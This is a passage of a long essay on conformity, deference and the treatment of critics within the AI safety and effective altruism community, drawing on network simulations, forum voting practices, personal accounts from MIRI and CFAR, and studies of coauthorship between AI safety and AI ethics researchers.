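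This is strong pressure, since at k = 0.1 a majority of one among a researcher's neighbours affects her choice four times as much as the real difference between the options. But the harm also grows with the number of options. At k = 0.5, groups with five options found the best one only 19 per cent of the time, about as often as by picking at random. Without pressure, they found it more than 88 per cent of the time.

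The pressure also hides what people believe. With k = 1, everyone acted alike in 99 per cent of simulations, but in only about 16 per cent did they also agree on which option was better. In the other simulations where everyone acted alike, some researchers privately preferred the option nobody was using, and they never tested it. An outsider who judged the group by its behaviour would have thought it united. McLean's interviews suggest that outsiders make a similar mistake about AI safety, though the interviews can't show how much of it comes from conformity.

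Dividing researchers into separate circles does not solve the problem. When Weatherall and O'Connor simulated two tightly knit groups joined by a single link, strong conformity left the groups permanently using different options in 25 to 50 per cent of cases. The person linked to the group with the better option could see its results and learn that its option was better, but she kept using her own group's option. The community was more varied, but one group could no longer learn from the other.

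Conformity can also do some good. If people have independent and mostly accurate hunches, and can see only one another's opinions, following the majority pools their information much as a vote does. Conformity also does less damage when one option is much better than the other. Weatherall and O'Connor suggest that this helps explain why English nobles took up smallpox inoculation faster than Vienna's doctors took up handwashing, since the nobles' own children were in danger and the doctors were risking only their patients.

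A group can also go wrong in this way when nobody wants to conform. Zollman (2025), in *Beliefs and Social Networks*, explains this with a bag that contains mostly red or mostly blue marbles. People take turns drawing three marbles in private, then announce which colour they think is more common. Suppose you are fourth in line and draw two blue and one red, but the three people before you have all said "red".

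The first person must have drawn at least two reds. With your own draw, the count is either three each or four to two in favour of red. The second person may have reasoned as you are doing, so their announcement adds only a little more support for red, and the third person's adds hardly any. So you say "red", and so does everyone after you. Economists call this an information cascade. Each person makes the best use of what they know, but after the first few announcements the group learns almost nothing from anyone's marbles.

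Laboratory groups mostly fail in this way too, even when experimenters pay people for correct answers. Some participants trust their own draw more than they should, which can help everyone after them by revealing new information. When people are free to talk, an easier remedy is for the fourth person to say, "I drew two blues, but I'm going with red because of you three." Researchers can do the same by stating what they concluded from their own evidence separately from what they believe because colleagues they respect believe it.

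Researchers have also tested the value of variety in the laboratory. In the experiments that Zollman's review covers, people in small networks searched for the best solution to an artificial problem, and limiting what they saw of one another's attempts sometimes improved the group's result. Both the models and the experiments suggest that variety helps on hard problems and makes little difference on easy ones. But the participants soon learned how well each attempt had scored, while AI safety researchers often can't tell how well their attempts have worked. The participants also didn't have to worry about funding. The experiments make it more plausible that a real field could give up on a good idea too soon, but neither they nor the models show how often AI safety has done so.

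### When variety costs too much

One serious objection is that there may not be time for variety. In simulations with 100 doctors, Rosenstock and colleagues found that the ring always settled on the better drug, while the fully connected group did so 99 per cent of the time. But the ring took 1,977 rounds on average, compared with 20 for the connected group. Few people would accept a hundredfold delay to avoid a 1 per cent chance of error, least of all if they thought catastrophe was near. Wu and O'Connor (2022) likewise warn in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* that measures that keep a field varied can do harm by delaying agreement on a theory that works.

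The ten researchers also gain less from variety when they are short of time. Suppose each has only a 10 per cent chance, rather than 30 per cent, of making a workable approach succeed before the deadline. Putting all ten on A then succeeds 33 per cent of the time, and the six-four split 31 per cent. The extra people on A are now useful because the others working on it will probably not finish in time.

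But the problem may also change while a field is hurrying to solve it. Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Pattathil argue in *Learning Diversity and Adaptation in Changing Environments* that a group adapts more slowly if all its members do whatever currently looks best, because they take longer to notice that conditions have changed. AI safety has already been through one such change, when language models turned out to be unlike the literal-minded genie. Short deadlines favour concentrating on one approach only if people can be fairly confident that it will still suit the AI systems that arrive.

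Some approaches also need a minimum number of people. Kitcher considered methods that make little progress at first, speed up once enough people join, and then level off. Suppose A and B are like this, and their best chances of working are still 50 and 30 per cent. If each approach needs five people to reach its best chance, dividing the ten equally succeeds 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if everyone works on A. If each needs all ten to reach its best chance, dividing them equally succeeds only 36 per cent of the time.

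Kitcher found that people in a large community can get stuck on one approach even when another deserves a team, because one person who switches alone achieves almost nothing. He thought the head of a laboratory could help by switching and taking the whole group along. A lone dissenter in AI safety has the same difficulty. If she has made no progress after two years, colleagues may conclude that her idea was bad, when it actually needed six people.

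Another assumption in the models is that a failed approach wastes only the effort put into it. That is reasonable for molecules and marbles, but some AI safety projects could make a catastrophe more likely. If work on B had a 15 per cent chance of causing a disaster that cancelled any success, the six-four split would do no better than putting everyone on A. Variety then doesn't protect the field, because the unilateralist's curse makes it likely that somebody will try the dangerous approach anyway. Colleagues have good reason to stop that person from going ahead, but much less reason to stop her from arguing that the approach is safe, because she may know something they don't.

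## How do researchers show disapproval of each other's projects?

Most people in the AI safety community cannot order a colleague to stop a project, but they can downvote her forum posts, criticise her work publicly, ignore it, advise her privately not to publish it, give it an unflattering label, or leave her out of an event, a job or a collaboration. She may learn something useful from any of these responses, but she may also read too much or too little into them.

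### Votes

Much of the field's discussion happens on LessWrong and the EA Forum, its counterpart in effective altruism. Readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the total is called karma. A downvote may mean that the reader found a comment false, rude, badly argued or off topic, and the author has to guess which. The author may also overestimate how many people disliked it, because established users can cast stronger votes. During one dispute about a charity evaluator, an EA Forum user complained of "drive-by downvoting" by such users, few of whom explained why.

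A single vote is especially bad at measuring the reception of a minority view. Suppose 20 people read a sceptical comment. Five agree with it and 15 disagree, though 12 of those 15 find it helpful. If everyone votes on agreement, the comment ends up at −10 and looks worthless. Both forums therefore let readers vote separately on whether a comment is worthwhile and whether they agree with it. The same comment could then score +14 for quality and −10 for agreement, and its author would know that most readers valued it even though most disagreed.

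The two votes sometimes give different results. In an argument over one controversial EA Forum post, a user pointed out that more readers had disagreed than agreed with it, and that the top comment disputed some of its claims. Will Aldred, another user, accepted this as a partial defence of the forum, but noted that the post had reached 85 karma. He thinks authors write what they expect readers to upvote, so high karma encourages similar posts even if most readers disagree with them.

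Some readers may also keep using karma to punish opinions. When a user argued that faster AI development would probably be good for the world, because people alive today would benefit from it, the comment's score fell below zero. In *casebash's Shortform*, casebash asked others not to vote it into the negative. The downvoters may have thought the comment was badly argued or just disliked its conclusion. To find out whether the second vote made readers fairer to unpopular views, someone would have to compare the scores of similar comments from before and after it was added.

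### Comments and silence

When a critic writes a comment, the author can answer it and other readers can judge the exchange. But the author may respond to the critic's standing as well as to the argument. Slattery (2023), in *Please help me sense-check my assumptions*, listed the beliefs behind his plans to help the AI safety movement grow, and asked readers to challenge them. In the discussion he considered the worries that Oliver Habryka and Ben Pace, who help run LessWrong, had published about such growth. He thought the worries were valid, and reasoned that he should be more worried than before because the two men were smarter than he was and knew the community better. He concluded that he should try to understand and address their concerns, but not that he should stop.

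The amount of criticism can be discouraging even when each comment is fair. JWS (2023), in *JWS's Quick takes*, wrote that many people find the EA Forum "anxiety inducing" because of all the criticism on it. A reader who makes one polite objection may not realize how it feels to receive ten in an evening.

Silence is harder to interpret than open criticism. People may ignore a post because it is dull, because it is obviously right, or because explaining what is wrong with it would take too long. Occasionally they may not reply because a full reply would spread dangerous information. An author who hears nothing can easily assume contempt when most people never read the post.

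Silence can also pass for agreement. In *University EA Groups Need Fixing*, Banerjee (2023) describes a retreat where people talked confidently about ideas he knew nothing about. He nodded and occasionally said "that makes sense". The people he was talking to could reasonably have thought he was convinced.

### Private advice and labels

Someone may advise a colleague not to publish a paper because it contains a dangerous detail or a bad argument, because it may embarrass the field, or only to protect the author from a hostile reception. If the adviser just says "I wouldn't publish this", the author can't tell which reason applies, and she may imagine a threat to her career. An adviser who is worried about one paragraph should point to it. Nobody else can correct the advice either, because it was given in private. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who wrote a critical paper on the study of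 existential risk, reported that people had discouraged them from publishing it.

Labels have the opposite problem, since everybody hears them. "Safetywashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", means presenting work as a contribution to safety when it mainly makes AI more powerful or makes a company look responsible. The accusation is sometimes true, but it combines a claim about what the work does with a claim about why people did it, and these need different evidence. A team can publish a method in good faith that also greatly advances AI capabilities, and it will then hear the label mainly as an attack on its honesty.

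People also use labels to dismiss critics. *Against EA Community Received Wisdom*, written by a doctoral student in technical AI safety at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tries to prevent this before starting its argument. The student gave AI more than a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone, had read Yudkowsky's essays and mostly liked them, and so was not "inferentially distant", meaning too many steps of reasoning away from the readers to understand them. The student was also "value-aligned", though disliked the term. The student evidently expected readers to look for a reason to dismiss a dissenter, but one person's precautions don't show how many readers would have done so.

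### Exclusion

People who are excluded usually have the least evidence of whether others disapprove of their work. A conference may have run out of places, a possible collaborator may be busy, and an employer may have found somebody better. A rejected grant application is just as ambiguous. People within the community rarely announce that they are avoiding someone, although some campaigners openly want to make it shameful to work for a frontier AI company.

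Researchers may not notice that they are showing disapproval. Banerjee was president of the effective altruism group at Columbia University and led its introductory course. In the last week of the course, he asked five students what they thought was the world's most pressing problem. Two picked global health, one picked climate change, and the other two, who had never studied or worked on AI, picked AI safety. He put his effort into getting those two to apply for conferences, workshops and advanced courses, and didn't follow up with the other three.

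Nobody told those three students that they had given the wrong answer. But Banerjee thinks people like them may conclude that effective altruism has no place for them, which would make each year's group more uniform. He adds that he may exaggerate the influence of people who lead such courses, since the students who stay may already have had similar views. If so, the group would look just as uniform to an outsider, but pressure would explain little of that uniformity.

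### An outside study of the field

Shazeda Ahmed, a researcher on technology and society, and four colleagues studied how such views take hold. Their paper, *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, appeared in the journal First Monday in April 2024. They treat AI safety as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and methods of producing knowledge, and ask how its members' social, intellectual and organisational habits keep it going. The study is qualitative and aims to describe the community in detail.

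In the abstract of a talk that Ahmed gave on the research at Princeton CITP, a centre for technology policy, she named the four parts of the field that the group had examined:

- career advice and web forums, where newcomers meet the ideas and one another;
- forecasting, which turns expectations about AI into numbers that other people can repeat;
- research papers on AI safety;
- prize competitions, whose sponsors choose the questions and reward the best answers.

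Ahmed and her colleagues found that these activities reinforce one another because they recruit people while also producing the field's knowledge. They illustrate this with an imaginary computer science student who joins a student group, reads *Superintelligence*, and spends time on forums about the future of AI. The student then takes a job at a company that builds language models and reads safety papers from the same forums in the evenings. Nobody pressures the student, but by the end, a serious doubt about AI risk would be awkward to raise with friends and might make the student's career look like a mistake.

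Navaie (2026), in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, examined ten papers on AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems' goals compatible with human values. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim, though nine discussed their limitations openly. This was a small pilot in which he did all the coding himself, but he calculates that probably at most about 28 per cent of such papers cite an independent check. When nobody has checked a result, readers have to rely more on their opinion of its author, so a bad reputation does the author more harm. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world, researchers worried about existential risk escaped some of academia's problems but may also have lost some of its strengths.

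Ahmed and her colleagues chose not to examine neighbouring communities in depth, such as AI ethics researchers who focus on present-day harms. Their study therefore can't show that AI safety is more conformist than other fields, and it doesn't measure how often people hide their doubts or lose opportunities by expressing them. They are also not neutral observers. Their paper appeared in a special issue on the ideologies of AI and the consolidation of power. Hendrix (2024) reports in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* that the issue's editors argued that a small group of industrialists constrains what computer scientists can say in print. On the podcast *AI Safety's Spiral of Urgency w/ Shazeda Ahmed*, Ahmed said that the community sustains itself through a sense of urgency that it keeps reproducing. But prominent insiders have described similar pressures themselves, which makes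 the study harder to dismiss as biased.

### Accounts from inside

Three months after joining the Columbia group, Banerjee flew to San Francisco for a conference, where he had about thirty one-to-one conversations, and then went to the retreat where he nodded along. Almost everyone there told him AI safety was the most important cause. He came home believing it and calling himself a longtermist, someone who gives great weight to how present actions affect the far future. Several months later he reread some critics of effective altruism and decided he had been "duped".

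He noticed that people at the retreat and later events approved when he said he cared about AI safety. Once he stopped giving it priority, they expected him to explain himself, though nobody had asked him to justify prioritizing it before. He accepted that AI safety might be the most important problem, but objected to how people came to believe that it was.

William MacAskill, a philosopher and one of the founders of effective altruism, replied to *University EA Groups Need Fixing* on 4 August 2023. He wrote that he too had felt what seemed like social pressure to hold particular beliefs, such as high estimates of existential risk from AI and certain unorthodox theories of rational choice. His biggest worry about his own beliefs was that he might have had very different ones if he had been around different people.

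MacAskill thought it was very hard for one group both to work out what is true and to change the world. He wrote that people who think the end of the world is imminent will see anyone who disagrees as "at best useless and at worst harmful", because they think that person is spreading misinformation. They can reach this view without being intolerant, since it follows naturally from believing that others are being persuaded to ignore a real danger. If the dispute were purely academic, they would lose nothing if their opponents won.

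Local groups make this worse, according to MacAskill, because they want to be successful and can easily count new AI safety researchers, but not people who thought hard and reached their own conclusions. He also thought the "vibe" was misleading, since leading researchers were often much less certain than newcomers supposed. Most researchers at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, for example, were fairly sceptical of existential risk from AI. McLean's interviews likewise suggest that newcomers may be conforming to a consensus that doesn't exist.

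Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, gave a more specific example. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith had estimated the risk from AI by dividing the path to catastrophe into steps and multiplying their probabilities. Six steps with a 70 per cent chance each would give an overall chance of about 12 per cent. Nate Soares of MIRI argued that this method is biased, partly because a catastrophe could happen in many different ways. Sempere felt that his friends expected him to accept this rebuttal outright, when he would rather have given it some weight. If Carlsmith's method gave 10 per cent and one that Soares preferred gave 80, somebody who found them equally credible could average them and settle on 45.

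A commenter who found Soares's argument persuasive replied that it was not a proof, and congratulated Sempere on resisting if people around him were treating it as one. But the commenter also thought that most of society puts more pressure on people to laugh at AI risk than the community puts on them to accept it. Someone who grew up thinking the idea was science fiction may need a group of friends who take it seriously before they can consider the arguments at all.

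Suspicion of pressure can distort the discussion too. An employee of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, told Sempere they found the case for a high risk fairly persuasive but lowered their estimate to about 5 per cent, partly because of worries like his. They saw that such discounting could tempt the most worried people to exaggerate so that others' discounted estimates would be closer to the truth. Another reader thought the temptation might exist but had not seen anyone give in to it.

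These accounts are anecdotes, and people who have had a bad experience are more likely to write about it. Banerjee's post reached 362 karma and drew more than a hundred comments, which suggests many readers valued it. But they may have upvoted it because the same thing had happened to them, or only because they were glad somebody had raised the subject. A private survey could measure the social pressure directly by asking people how likely they think an AI catastrophe is and what figure they would give in front of their colleagues, then comparing the two answers.

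### How much deference is too much?

Some people repeat a colleague's opinion out of reasonable deference rather than pressure. In *Deference Culture in EA*, Joey Savoie (2022) argues that how much a person should defer depends on how much they know and how much time they have. Someone who has read one book about effective altruism can sensibly donate to the charities recommended by GiveWell, a charity evaluator. But he thinks it is a loss if someone with years of experience, who knows of good opportunities that others have missed, splits her donation among the standard funds because she assumes the grantmakers know better. He also thinks she should defer less on questions of value, such as how much extra income is worth as much as saving a life, because experts have no special authority on such questions.

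Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, asked what Savoie was comparing effective altruism with. In his experience, law students and graduate students may defer just as much without saying so, whereas effective altruists tend to admit it. Another commenter replied that effective altruism should be compared with the standards it claims to follow. Kokotajlo accepted this, and thought more people in the movement should defer less, especially about when advanced AI will arrive.

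In a separate discussion, one user said that environmentalism, academia and Unitarian Universalism, a liberal religious movement, were all more deferential than effective altruism. A second user, who had spent nine years in physics and materials science, said that scientists at least defer to real experts, while effective altruists sometimes defer to bloggers who know nothing about the subject. The first user then admitted to confusing deference to leaders with deference to orthodoxy. Neither had any data, though both may be right about the people they knew.

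Stefan Schubert, a researcher on effective altruism, thought that many effective altruists defer too little. He argued that people naturally give their own opinions too much weight, and that forum critics often fail to ask whether others who have studied the question for longer have seen something the critics missed. Joey Savoie replied that the hours people have spent on a question can mislead, because an institute may hire people who already share its outlook, and outsiders often overestimate how carefully anyone has investigated it.

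He also pointed out that experienced people had advised against some very valuable projects. His examples were Charity Entrepreneurship, the charity incubator he helped to found, and FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was giving large sums to AI safety. FTX's collapse five months later, in one of the largest frauds in American history, shows that advice to stop a project can seem timid for years before anyone learns whether it was right.

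Another reply challenged the idea that people who respect each other's judgment should average their opinions. Suppose two researchers both start at 50 per cent on some claim and study separate evidence. One reaches 80 per cent and the other 70. The average is 75, but the second researcher also found evidence for the claim, which should make the first more confident. By Bayes' rule, the first should multiply her odds of 4 to 1 by 7 to 3, which gives about 90 per cent. This works only if the two reached their conclusions independently, and fewer people will do so over time in a group whose members often defer to each other.

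### Self-censorship without a censor

Suppose ten researchers share an office, and six of them privately doubt a forecast that everyone there seems to accept. Each of the six would voice her doubt only after hearing two colleagues do so, so all six keep quiet and each believes she is nearly alone. If two of them happened to mention it over lunch, the other four would join in, and everyone would learn that most of the office doubts the forecast.

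Even if the six have kind colleagues, whoever speaks first must spend time defending herself and may wonder whether it will affect her next reference, while everyone shares the benefit of a better forecast. It is therefore easier for each of them to wait. Their colleagues can't reassure them either, because they don't know that any of the six has something to say.

The people in charge may also encourage agreement without meaning to. Banerjee once organised a retreat for students from four universities, and was pleased with how people treated one another. Afterwards he felt like a failure because he hadn't convinced any of them to take effective altruism seriously, although he knew this wasn't necessarily the goal. An organiser who feels that way will probably be a little warmer to students who agree, and the students will notice.

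He suggests that experienced members more often ask newcomers who say they care about AI safety to explain why. Some newcomers might change their minds, and the rest would have to give reasons, as only dissenters have to do now.

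## What happened to people who questioned the community's priorities?

A few people have publicly questioned what the community works on or how it makes decisions, and some of these disputes are documented well enough to show how others treated the critics. A critic who got a reply may still have been penalized, since the same person can get a thoughtful answer from one colleague and lose another as a friend.

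### A centre for clear thinking picks a cause

The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) was a small non-profit that ran workshops on how to reason better. Many supporters liked it because it seemed neutral between causes, since its lessons might help someone working on malaria or homelessness as much as someone working on AI. On 3 December 2016, Anna Salamon, one of its leaders, announced in *CFAR’s new focus, and AI Safety* that it would concentrate on people trying to reduce existential risk, above all from AI.

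Salamon thought that poor collective thinking held back AI safety more than a shortage of supporters did. She saw making AI safe as a research problem on which nobody yet had opinions that others could simply copy. She therefore thought the centre's staff should teach general thinking skills rather than spread their own favourite strategy, and should be free to disagree with the centre's official view.

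Some objectors agreed with her about AI. One commenter on *CFAR's new focus, and AI Safety* feared that participants would feel even more pressure to accept that AI safety was important instead of thinking it through for themselves. The commenter would have preferred a second organisation to take on the new mission. Someone who had enjoyed the May workshop said they had been willing to attend partly because CFAR was separate from MIRI, or at least pretended to be, since the two shared staff and offices. This person was very sceptical of MIRI's work on AI but still followed it and was open to persuasion, so a centre that wants to improve thinking about AI has good reason to keep such people involved.

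Nine days later Salamon replied in *Further discussion of CFAR's focus on AI safety*, explaining which parts of neutrality the centre would keep. The centre would tell students whatever they would want to know, even if the staff thought some of it was misleading. It would introduce them to skilled thinkers of any viewpoint, and would avoid methods that worked less well once students understood them. One reader gave the example of a libertarian asking a social democrat about tax policy. She could give him only the evidence for her own side, but Salamon's promise would require her to give him at least everything relevant that she knows.

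Two colleagues had joined in 2012 to build an organisation that was neutral between causes, and she also admitted that she had handled this badly, through lack of planning rather than deceit.

The most detailed objection came from a donor, a lawyer who worked on homelessness and had attended one of the earliest courses. The donor argued that if the centre's staff worked and socialised almost entirely with people who worried about AI, they would be tempted to discover and teach only the ways of reasoning that supported that worry. Outsiders would also struggle to tell whether the centre was succeeding. Someone who campaigns against nuclear weapons for ten years without getting rid of a single warhead knows the campaign isn't going well, but progress on AI risk is much harder to measure. The donor also wondered how many of the best experts would still be able to accuse the centre of failure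 if it had trained them all.

This donor was happy for the centre to run some seminars for AI researchers, but doubted that going from half of the seminars to all of them would achieve much. Another reader answered that the benefit was coordination. People who know that everyone around them is committed to AI safety can make plans that depend on one another, which they can't do if their organisation is vague about its purpose. The donor thought the disagreement was really about personal identity, since people who already worked on AI mostly liked the change and a lawyer who worked on homelessness didn't.

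The critics got prompt, polite answers, and nothing in the exchange suggests anyone penalised them, but CFAR's decision stood. One donor expected to stop giving, and another did stop. The second had already suspected CFAR of favouring certain causes, so the centre may never have been as neutral as its supporters hoped. By announcing its aim, CFAR at least let people know what they were joining, but it also left doubters with one fewer place to learn from this community without appearing to take its side on AI.

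### Jessica Taylor and her former colleagues

Jessica Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 to 2017. Taylor (2021) wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that she had loved much of the research and made many of her friends there, but had been too afraid to say much in public about the rest of her experience.

In 2017 the leaders of both organisations came to expect human-level AI much sooner than they had before. Taylor disagreed. She recalled that people tried hard to persuade her, and told her that she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in general terms. Someone in the community told her that if she disagreed, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at judging how to reason. She added that Yudkowsky would reject that argument. When she wanted to publish a blog post estimating when AI would arrive, someone discouraged her, saying that serious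 discussion of the question would make it arrive sooner. Executives also discouraged her from revealing things that could harm the two organisations' "brand".

MIRI had become secretive too. By Taylor's account, researchers were not supposed to ask one another what they were working on, and had to go through an executive who could connect people with similar projects. She later pointed out that this secrecy also hid the information a researcher would need to judge whether it was necessary. That is a serious problem with any such policy, even a justified one, because a researcher who is told only that a subject is too dangerous to discuss has to trust her employer or leave.

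A former colleague whose time at MIRI almost exactly matched Taylor's confirmed anonymously that its leaders had repeatedly tried to change people's minds about when AI would arrive. The colleague saw nothing sinister in this, because the leaders sincerely believed that AI might come soon, and because a team that at least took the possibility seriously would have a better chance of success. The colleague also remembered some secrecy, but not a rule against knowing roughly what others were doing. Taylor's memory and the colleague's could both be accurate, since an executive may have told one of them something and not the other.

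Soares, who led MIRI at the time, endorsed most of the colleague's account and thought Taylor was truthfully reporting what she remembered, but he felt she had misunderstood him. She recalled him saying that "we" had to use an advanced AI to help create a digital copy of a human mind. He said that this had only been his best concrete idea, that he hadn't been especially confident in it, and that by "we" he had meant humanity rather than MIRI. He was reluctant to reply because people might be less willing to criticise a former employer if they expected it to argue back. Taylor thanked him and added a link to his comment in her post.

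One reader of this exchange argued that MIRI was trying to campaign and do research at once. Honest economists at a libertarian campaign group, for example, may hesitate to tell their boss if they find signs that taxes are sometimes good for the economy, even if the group has never punished an employee for such a finding. Another reader replied that MIRI had published almost nothing for four years and was plainly not a campaign group. But the same difficulty can arise in any organisation whose leaders have publicly committed themselves to an answer, whether or not it campaigns.

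Salamon went further than Soares, writing that at CFAR she had told different employees different stories about how their work would help save the world, and had withheld information to have more control. She said she had never told anyone something she believed to be false, but thought she had been more manipulative than she let on. She still guessed that CFAR was less corrupt than most non-profits of its size and age. Someone who had worked there from 2016 to 2020 rejected another commenter's much harsher accusations, and remembered a small group of independent people with different views about existential risk. He did think he had deferred too readily to Salamon at first, as young people often do with someone they admire.

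But much of the argument was about what had caused Taylor's severe mental-health crisis in October 2017. She believed that the atmosphere around MIRI had contributed to it. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and well-known blogger in the rationalist community, commented that she had left out the influence of someone outside both organisations, whom he considered largely responsible. Taylor disputed this in a follow-up, *Occupational Infohazards*. She also wrote there that her post had more than 200 karma before his comment and had since fallen to 61, while his comment had reached 382.

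Strangers cannot work out from a forum thread what caused Taylor's illness, and the causes have little bearing on whether someone at MIRI discouraged her from publishing a forecast. LessWrong did not yet have a separate agreement vote, so a reader who thought her account of the crisis was incomplete could only downvote the whole post, including claims that her former colleagues had partly confirmed. According to *Experimental Two-Axis Voting*, the site's staff asked Taylor whether they could try the agreement vote on her follow-up, because threads like this one tended to go badly.

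Taylor got detailed answers, some of which supported her. She also lost a lot of karma, though nobody can tell how many voters wanted to punish her for criticising MIRI. She was talked out of a post about forecasts, but later published work much like it.

### Criticising the people who might fund you

In "Democratising Risk", published in December 2021, Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp argued that the study of existential risk lacked a rigorous and safe method. Its most influential approach, which they called "techno-utopian", measures a catastrophe partly by the loss of a vast and technologically advanced future. This mixes up the question of what could kill people with that of which future is worth having. Suppose a plan would make extinction much less likely but keep humanity on Earth forever. Someone who only wants to prevent extinction would welcome the plan, while a techno-utopian might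 call it an existential catastrophe.

They also thought that a small group with unusual values should not decide for everyone how to respond to such risks, especially if it might recommend drastic measures. They complained of a double standard. The field had readily adopted "differential technological development", the idea of speeding up protective technologies and slowing down dangerous ones, although hardly any peer-reviewed research supported it. Yet it strongly resisted their case for more democracy, which they thought had a great deal of evidence behind it.

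More than twenty people reviewed the paper. Cremer and Kemp had sought out about half of them as likely sceptics. The published version was the 28th. Many effective altruists among the reviewers judged the arguments on their merits and improved them. Others accused Cremer and Kemp of bad intentions or a lack of rigour. Some said that the community already welcomed criticism and that no techno-utopian approach existed, and then tried to stop the paper's publication. Cremer and Kemp wrote that they had lost "sleep, time, friends, collaborators, and mentors" in these disagreements.

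According to Cremer and Kemp, the people who tried to stop the paper were mostly afraid of offending funders. Senior scholars told the pair privately that criticizing leading figures could mean losing funding from effective altruist sources such as Open Philanthropy, then the largest funder in the field. Cremer and Kemp said they didn't know whether this fear was justified.

Fear of losing funding can silence people even if it is mostly unjustified. Suppose each of 20 researchers wants to write a critical paper but thinks she would have a 10 per cent chance of losing her next grant if she published it. The grant pays her whole salary and the paper would earn her little, so all 20 keep quiet. If they are right about the odds, only about two of them would have lost a grant. If there was no such risk, none of them would have, and the field would still be missing 20 papers. Some people did thank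 the authors in private for publishing what they would not have dared to write. Others agreed with the arguments but asked the authors not to mention their names.

MacAskill replied soon after publication. He said he was on holiday and had only skimmed the paper, but was sorry that its authors had faced discouragement and had needed to worry about money. He offered to fund detailed critical work on effective altruism and longtermism, or on the practical conclusions people drew from them, and promised to consider suggestions by the end of January. Another reader called this "a beautifully accepting response to criticism".

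The offer was generous, and because it came publicly from one of the movement's founders, it probably reassured some potential critics. It addressed Cremer and Kemp's complaint about how people had treated them, but not yet the arguments in their paper. It also left critics asking for money from the people they wanted to criticise. Cremer and Kemp had called for more independent sources of funding, protection for whistle-blowers, and some bottom-up control over how money was distributed, so that critics wouldn't have to rely on anyone's goodwill.

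Of all the critics here, these two have the best claim to have suffered for their criticism, since they describe broken friendships and working relationships rather than only fears. But we have only their account. Some former collaborators may have thought the paper was poor and not wanted to be associated with it, which is a legitimate reason to stop working with someone. The two critics also don't say that any funder turned them down because of the paper.

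### Shallow and deep criticism

A little over a year later, in January 2023, about ten effective altruists, most of whom worked on existential risk, anonymously published "Doing EA Better". They had begun writing it before FTX collapsed. It was more than 20,000 words long, and not every contributor agreed with all of it. They chose anonymity because they feared for their careers and future grants.

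Their best-known argument was that effective altruism was admirably open to shallow criticism but remarkably resistant to deep criticism. Shallow criticism proposes small technical changes in the community's own vocabulary. A post arguing that a charity evaluator had used the wrong discount rate would be an example. Deep criticism suggests that something fundamental is wrong, names powerful people, or sounds as if an outsider wrote it. On this view, the community could keep improving its methods without noticing that it was heading in the wrong direction.

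In 2022, someone entered an essay about conflicts of interest in a contest for criticism of effective altruism. The essay warned of the risks of taking money from cryptocurrency billionaires such as FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried. The essayist used a pseudonym out of fear for their career, and the essay won nothing. A related comment gave several reasons to be wary of Bankman-Fried, and the commenter deleted it after readers heavily downvoted it. FTX collapsed that November.

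The example shows that readers treated a good warning badly, but it is weaker evidence of a general pattern, because most entries to any contest win nothing and the authors chose this one after events had made it look wise. Their distinction between deep and shallow criticism is also weak, because if people call a criticism "deep" partly because the community resisted it, the claim that the community resists deep criticism will always be true. In a fairer test, readers would rate the depth and quality of many criticisms without knowing how the community had received them, and researchers would then check whether deep criticisms were received worse than shallow ones of equal quality.

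The authors also wrote that critics learn to watch their tone, add unnecessary caveats and reassurances, or pretend to be asking naive questions. Anyone who contradicts the usual views outright risks being seen as not "value-aligned". In theory the term means sharing the goal of doing as much good as possible, but the authors thought that in practice it meant accepting a package of beliefs, including longtermism, utilitarianism and the techno-utopian view of existential risk. If they are right, an employer who hires only value-aligned people is selecting for agreement with these beliefs as well as for commitment, perhaps without realizing it.

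Prominent funders had said that they valued pluralism and that applicants should feel free to disagree with them. The authors believed the funders meant it, but they also saw that grantmakers had similar backgrounds and opinions, that donors and leading scholars were often friends, and that grants seemed to go to a fairly narrow range of projects. They thought a researcher with a critical idea would therefore be sensible to put it aside. They concluded that "verbal assurances" could not solve the problem and that the institutions had to change, by bringing in people with other academic backgrounds, politics and life experiences, and by making decisions depend less on a few closely connected people.

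Readers debated "Doing EA Better" at length, but there is little sign that anyone adopted its main proposals. In December 2023 the EA Forum let its users vote on how to divide a small donation fund, though the vote may have had nothing to do with the critics, and the large funders went on choosing their own grants. The authors were anonymous, which protected them from any penalty they might have faced but also makes it impossible to tell whether readers would have penalised them.

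### Who writes papers with whom

Some of the people who most strongly question the community's priorities were never part of it. Many researchers in AI ethics think that talk of extinction draws money and attention away from people AI is already hurting. Some AI safety researchers reply that calls for "justice" or "inclusivity" are too vague for an engineer to act on. If this disagreement led the two fields to avoid each other, each would lose its best-informed critics.

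Roytburg and Miller, in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2026), measured how often they work together. They started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences on machine learning, language processing, and AI ethics and security, published between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 keywords typical of safety research and 102 typical of ethics research, then had a language model discard papers that only seemed relevant. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors. Each paper got the score

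safety keywords ÷ (safety keywords + ethics keywords)

so a paper that scored 1 counted as pure safety and one that scored 0 as pure ethics. A paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword would score 0.75 and count as mixed. Roytburg and Miller scored authors in a similar way, and mapped who had written papers with whom among the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers.

Roytburg and Miller found that 83.1 per cent of the ties were within the same group. Random pairing would have given about half, since the two groups are of similar size. To check that this wasn't chance, they randomly shuffled the authors' labels and, separately, rewired the ties while keeping each author's number of ties the same, 1,000 times each. The random versions almost never showed as much separation. The few links between the groups also depended on a small number of people. The share of ties within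 the same group rose to 90.7 per cent when Roytburg and Miller removed the 400 best-connected authors.

The separation is real, but the 83.1 per cent figure may overstate it. Roytburg and Miller also report that 73.5 per cent of safety researchers' ties and 68.2 per cent of ethics researchers' ties were within their own group. These three figures are consistent only if every tie is within safety, within ethics or between the two. The calculation therefore seems to leave out mixed authors or assign them to one side, although they made up 51 per cent of the authors with at least two papers. A single stray keyword may have put some of them in the mixed group, but others probably work in both fields, and we can learn little about them from the 83.1 per cent figure.

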